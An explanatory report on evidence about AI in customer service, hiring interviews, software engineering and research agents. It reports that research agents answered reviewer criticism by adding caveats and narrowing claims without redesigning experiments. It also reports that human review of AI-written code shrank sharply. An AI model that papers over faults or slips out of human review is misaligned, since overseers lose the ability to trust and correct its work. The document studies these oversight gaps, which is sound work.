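The best-known study of AI in customer service tested a tool that assisted human agents instead of replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents as their employer gradually introduced an assistant based on a language model. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

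Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a 2023 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the productivity gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the better agents' ways of handling problems, which those agents already knew.

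The study shows that people with AI did better than people without it, but not whether the AI could have done the work alone. It also doesn't show what the employer did with the extra capacity. If the number of issues stayed the same, a 15% gain would let 87 agents do the work of 100.

### Klarna's claims and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the standard example of a company that replaced service staff and later regretted it. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes. Finextra reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 employees over the year by not replacing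 people who left, and he hoped to reduce the number to 2,000.

If 700 people handled 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 150 per working day, or one roughly every three minutes. That is believable for simple questions, especially if agents handle several chats at once. But the number of chats doesn't measure how well the assistant handled them, and two-thirds of chats is probably less than two-thirds of the work if the assistant gets the easy ones.

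In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always speak to a person. According to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*, he acknowledged that relying on AI had cut costs but lowered quality. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which people log in and work remotely.

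Klarna kept the assistant, however, and it was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it was already paying through other companies. The assistant had handled only two-thirds of chats from the start, so FinTech Weekly's description of the earlier approach as "AI-only support" is inaccurate.

By early 2026, Klarna claimed that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*, Wilson (2026) describes the company's position in July 2026 as AI for routine questions and people for complex or sensitive ones, which is the routing design from the first section.

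Nearly all of this evidence comes from Klarna itself. The company also says that repeat issues have fallen by 25% since the launch, but other changes, such as a clearer app or a different mix of customers, could explain the drop. The chief executive's admission about quality is somewhat more credible than his earlier boasts because it was against his interest, but he gave no measurements. Klarna's experience is decent evidence that a large company can automate most routine chats and still want people available, but it doesn't show how much better or worse the service became.

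### Assisted and automated service at Alibaba

Two experiments on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, measured this. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 fairly new customer service agents in early 2024. Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

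*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 workers in August 2024. For a randomly chosen group, an AI agent handled entire chats about standard problems while the worker watched and could take over. A monitoring program also handed the worker chats that seemed to be going wrong. The other workers handled everything themselves. Despite the paper's title, the workers supervising the AI were on the loop rather than in it.

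| Compared with people working without the AI | AI suggests, person answers | AI answers, person supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 1% shorter | 15% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.41 lower |
| Customers returning with the same problem | No clear change within three days | No clear change within seven days |

Compared with ordinary service, customers liked assisted service slightly more and automated service considerably less, but neither clearly changed how often they came back. The two experiments covered different workers, months and chats, so the difference between the columns is only a rough guide to how assisted and automated service compare. A direct test would randomly assign similar customers to all three kinds of service.

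Automation may also have increased repeat contact. The estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error that allows for a rise of about five. The increase was not statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by day, but it was when they analysed the data by hour.

Across all chats in Alibaba's second experiment, 43% of customers returned with the same problem within a week, even though people handled almost all of them. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume a problem is solved because the customer has stopped replying.

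#### Who gained from the assistant

The assistant's average effect was small partly because agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer customers also stayed the same, so a better conversation didn't necessarily lead to a better solution.

As in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the weakest agents gained most. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings and lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines. When these agents used it, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply.

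The size of these differences is doubtful. If the effect on the one group without a significant change was zero, the five groups' effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect of 0.04. Differences in how many ratings each group received could explain some of that gap. Agents who had an unusually good or bad month may also have moved back towards the average, as they would have done without AI.

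#### When the supervisor took over

The AI agent finished only 35% of its chats without a person, although Alibaba had selected the problems as suitable for it. Wang and colleagues matched each of its chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start:

| How the AI's chat ended | Share | Length | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
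| Program handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program handed over an unhappy customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower (borderline) |

(The paper gives the changes in length as logarithms and reads them as percentages, so its figure for the first row is 64.6%.)

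Workers rescued chats well after technical failures, but this took extra time. They did badly with customers who were already frustrated, and seemed to try less hard with them, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the handover came too late and workers saw these chats as hopeless. The matching can't fully rule out the customers' own mood as an explanation, since someone who loses patience with an AI might have lost patience with a person too.

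The first row matters most for outcome-based pricing. The customers in that row returned no more often than those served by a person, so it seems fair to count their chats as resolved, but they gave much lower ratings. A business that tracked only resolutions would miss their dissatisfaction. Similarly, Jiang's 2025 thesis, *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?*, pools 170 studies and finds that AI improves what customers do more reliably than how they feel about it.

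Supervising the AI had an unexpected benefit for the chats that workers still handled themselves. Workers switched away from these chats less often, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher. They made up 94% of all chats, so this small gain offset the large loss on the AI's chats, and the overall average rating didn't fall. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once about 18% of chats were suitable for the AI. But handing over more chats would free more of the workers' time, so the true threshold could be higher.

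### AI interviews, human decisions

The largest experiment on automated job interviews also involved customer service. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other businesses. PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned eligible applicants to interview with a human recruiter, interview with an AI voice agent, or choose between the two.

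The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, could ask its own follow-up questions, and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. PSG's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Retention rose by more than offers did, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people who soon left. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also finds that the people hired were no less productive.

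When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average, so an employer that offers a choice should expect the two groups to differ. Applicants in the AI and human groups were about equally willing to recommend the company. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems.

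Jabarian and Henkel think the AI got more useful information because it was more consistent. Its interviews covered more topics on average, though the difference was modest. They classed 42% of its interviews as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'.

AI interviews save recruiters less time than it first appears. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI's interview as one of their own, presumably because they hadn't been there. If an interview takes 20 minutes and a review normally takes five, the AI would cut the recruiter's time from 25 minutes to ten rather than five.

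### Why this isn't checking the AI's work

A person who checks an AI's answer may simply approve it. PSG's voice agent interviewed applicants but did not evaluate them, so recruiters had to form their own opinions, with a separate test score to help them. They gave the test more weight and the interview less when the AI had done the interviewing.

PSG's approach resembles the experiments in which people and AI divided the work, which showed larger gains over people alone. At PSG, the AI did the part that benefits from being done the same way thousands of times, while a recruiter still had to approve every offer. At Alibaba, the AI handled the whole conversation, and the worker often joined after the customer had lost patience.

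Dividing the work between an AI interviewer and a recruiter doesn't remove every risk. If the AI never asks about a gap in someone's work history, the recruiter can't ask later. But a recruiter who reviews the interview can see that the answer is missing, which is easier than working out why a score is wrong.

In the human group, recruiters judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while in the AI group they judged interviews they had taken no part in. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores, mostly by giving fewer low ones. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having different interviewers and judges, which a company could do without AI. The experiment could have tested this by adding a group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided.

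*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, though the researchers had registered their plans in advance and PSG had no part in the analysis. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can conduct structured interviews for entry-level jobs, but it doesn't show that AI could make the hiring decisions, because AI made none of them.

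## How much human involvement do software and research agents still need?

AI agents write most of the code at some companies, and in one test they did all the engineering for two research projects. People still choose the work and judge the result, and nobody has measured how much of that agents could take over. Most studies compare developers who use AI with developers who don't, so they can't show whether people are still needed.

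### Slower, and convinced they were faster

In early 2025, AI tools slowed down a group of experienced programmers who believed the tools were speeding them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers. They supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

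In a trial, tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to offer them. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to newer or less familiar projects. The models tested are also now several generations old.

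METR (2026) tried to update the result with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

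A trial can miss a large gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. It also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, because they did other work while they waited.

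### When code arrives faster than people can read it

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

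By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The changes also got longer, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused only part of the increase. Comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, He et al. estimated that AI had raised output by about 46% at the April level of use. Two other methods gave average effects of 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption. Neither was statistically significant, though He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

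The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI helped less, or did harm, on large, mature projects.

Review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer faced about twice as many changes, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Reading everything as carefully as before would have taken each reviewer roughly three and a half times as many hours.

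They didn't spend that time. The company's percentages imply approximately these numbers for every 100 pull requests before the push for AI:

| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. To compensate, the company expanded AI review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically.

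Quality didn't visibly collapse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults, or the missing human reviews wouldn't have caught many. He and colleagues had no data on outages, security holes or how hard the code will be to maintain, so there may also be faults that nobody has found yet.

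Human review also slowed down the changes that received it. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A company that sets a target only for merged pull requests rewards people for reviewing less code and reviewing it less thoroughly.

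### Much more code, a few more releases

Pull requests don't reach customers, so a better test is whether customers get more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared users of AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

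The gain from AI shrank at each later stage of software development. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that developers using AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev's earlier coverage of the study showed an even larger contrast, with the newest agents raising lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which the slowest human step holds back the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity well below one means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simple version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

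*output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1 ÷ 0.25), and both inputs start at 1. If AI input rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. A further tenfold increase in AI input would bring the gain only to 26%, but 10% more human effort instead, with AI input still up by 180%, would bring it to 36%. A company in this position would gain more from freeing up its reviewers than from buying faster agents.

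Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a company that publishes an update every two weeks can put twice as many improvements into each one without changing its schedule. Demirer and colleagues partly address this by looking at four app marketplaces, where they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. But better software could leave total use unchanged, because people have limited time for apps.

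### One engineer, many agents and a set of tests

Tests can take over some of the checking if somebody has already written them. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a programming language called Zig. Memory errors kept causing crashes, so in 2026 he used AI agents to move it to Rust, a language designed to prevent many such errors. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

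The developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes trial runs and "adversarial review", in which agents look for faults in other agents' work. He jokes that Sumner spent much longer promising a blog post about the port than finishing the port itself. Sumner had promised the post for two months, so the port must have taken less time than that.

Willison later found the names of 563 source files from the Rust version inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Sumner would have had to read more than nine a day to finish them within two months, while also directing the agents. He could rely on tests instead, because the old version of Bun already defined the correct results. A test that runs a JavaScript program and checks its output works the same way whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner announced at one stage that the new version passed 99.8% of the tests on one type of Linux system.

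Tests can't entirely replace reading the code, because they check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Tests also played no part in the decision to switch languages. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that Sumner, as a newcomer to Zig, rushed into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results. Kelley considers this attitude healthy, particularly in young people. But if it also shaped Bun's early code, Zig wasn't the only cause of the bugs. Kelley created Zig, so he has a reason to defend it, but Sumner also says that other Zig users don't have these bugs.

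Engineers who haven't read the code may also need an agent to repair it. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

By July 2026 the Rust version of Bun was apparently running on millions of devices as part of Claude Code, though it was not yet in an ordinary release. This is good evidence that one engineer can direct a very large port when thorough tests exist. A new product has no old version to match, so a person has to decide what the tests should require.

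### Agents that could run a study but not rescue it

Open-ended research has no answer key either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and separate computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

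The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering. They had searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to patch the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

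The agents went wrong when their first ideas failed. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches after small experiments, all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of this kind could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

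The agents asked AI reviewers to assess their drafts, and the reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave serious and minor criticisms about equal weight.

It is still unclear whether an AI reviewer could replace humans in judging research. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. It reports that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI were correct, but that a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

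The AI conference AAAI had similar results when it added AI reviews to human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model, though stronger models have appeared since.

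Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research alone, so their results don't show how much human help the agents would have needed to produce an acceptable paper. David Africa, another of the original authors, wrote in a progress report that the agent's ideas became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. A supervisor who saw this could have sent the agent back to a better idea. If an hour of such advice each day had been enough, the agents would still have saved the researchers a great deal of work.

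### What AI companies say about their own research

Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed human intervention, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). OpenAI had just announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction.

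The figure covers only successful tasks, and it doesn't show how much help people gave. A researcher who types one sentence and one who spends three hours fixing the code both count as having intervened. For the same reason, time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, are a poor guide to how much supervision it needs at work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge who led it. The figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still need a person's help with all of it.

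### Which human contributions has anyone measured?

None of these studies measured the value of choosing the right question. In METR's trials, developers picked their tasks before those tasks were randomly assigned, and Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions that experts had already chosen. The closest evidence is a May 2026 METR survey, in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employers. METR suggests that people use AI to do extra tasks that are quick but less important, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. If so, choosing what to do becomes more important as the work itself takes less time. However, METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates like these.

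Researchers have measured judgement a little better. On two projects, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could receive accurate criticism and still fail to work out how to address it. They didn't test whether a person given the same AI reviews would have made better decisions.

There is little evidence on how many errors people catch. He and colleagues counted reviews, but a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely or not at all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the oversight that AI work needs from the oversight that people achieve. Automation can widen the gap between the two by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check work. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies re-examine past work to find out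 how well their oversight caught errors, though they expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they propose.

A software company could get a more direct answer by choosing low-risk changes at random to skip human review, then recording which ones caused faults. If 2% of unreviewed changes cause a fault and human review cuts that to 1.5%, the company would need about 10,800 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in a few months if most were low-risk.
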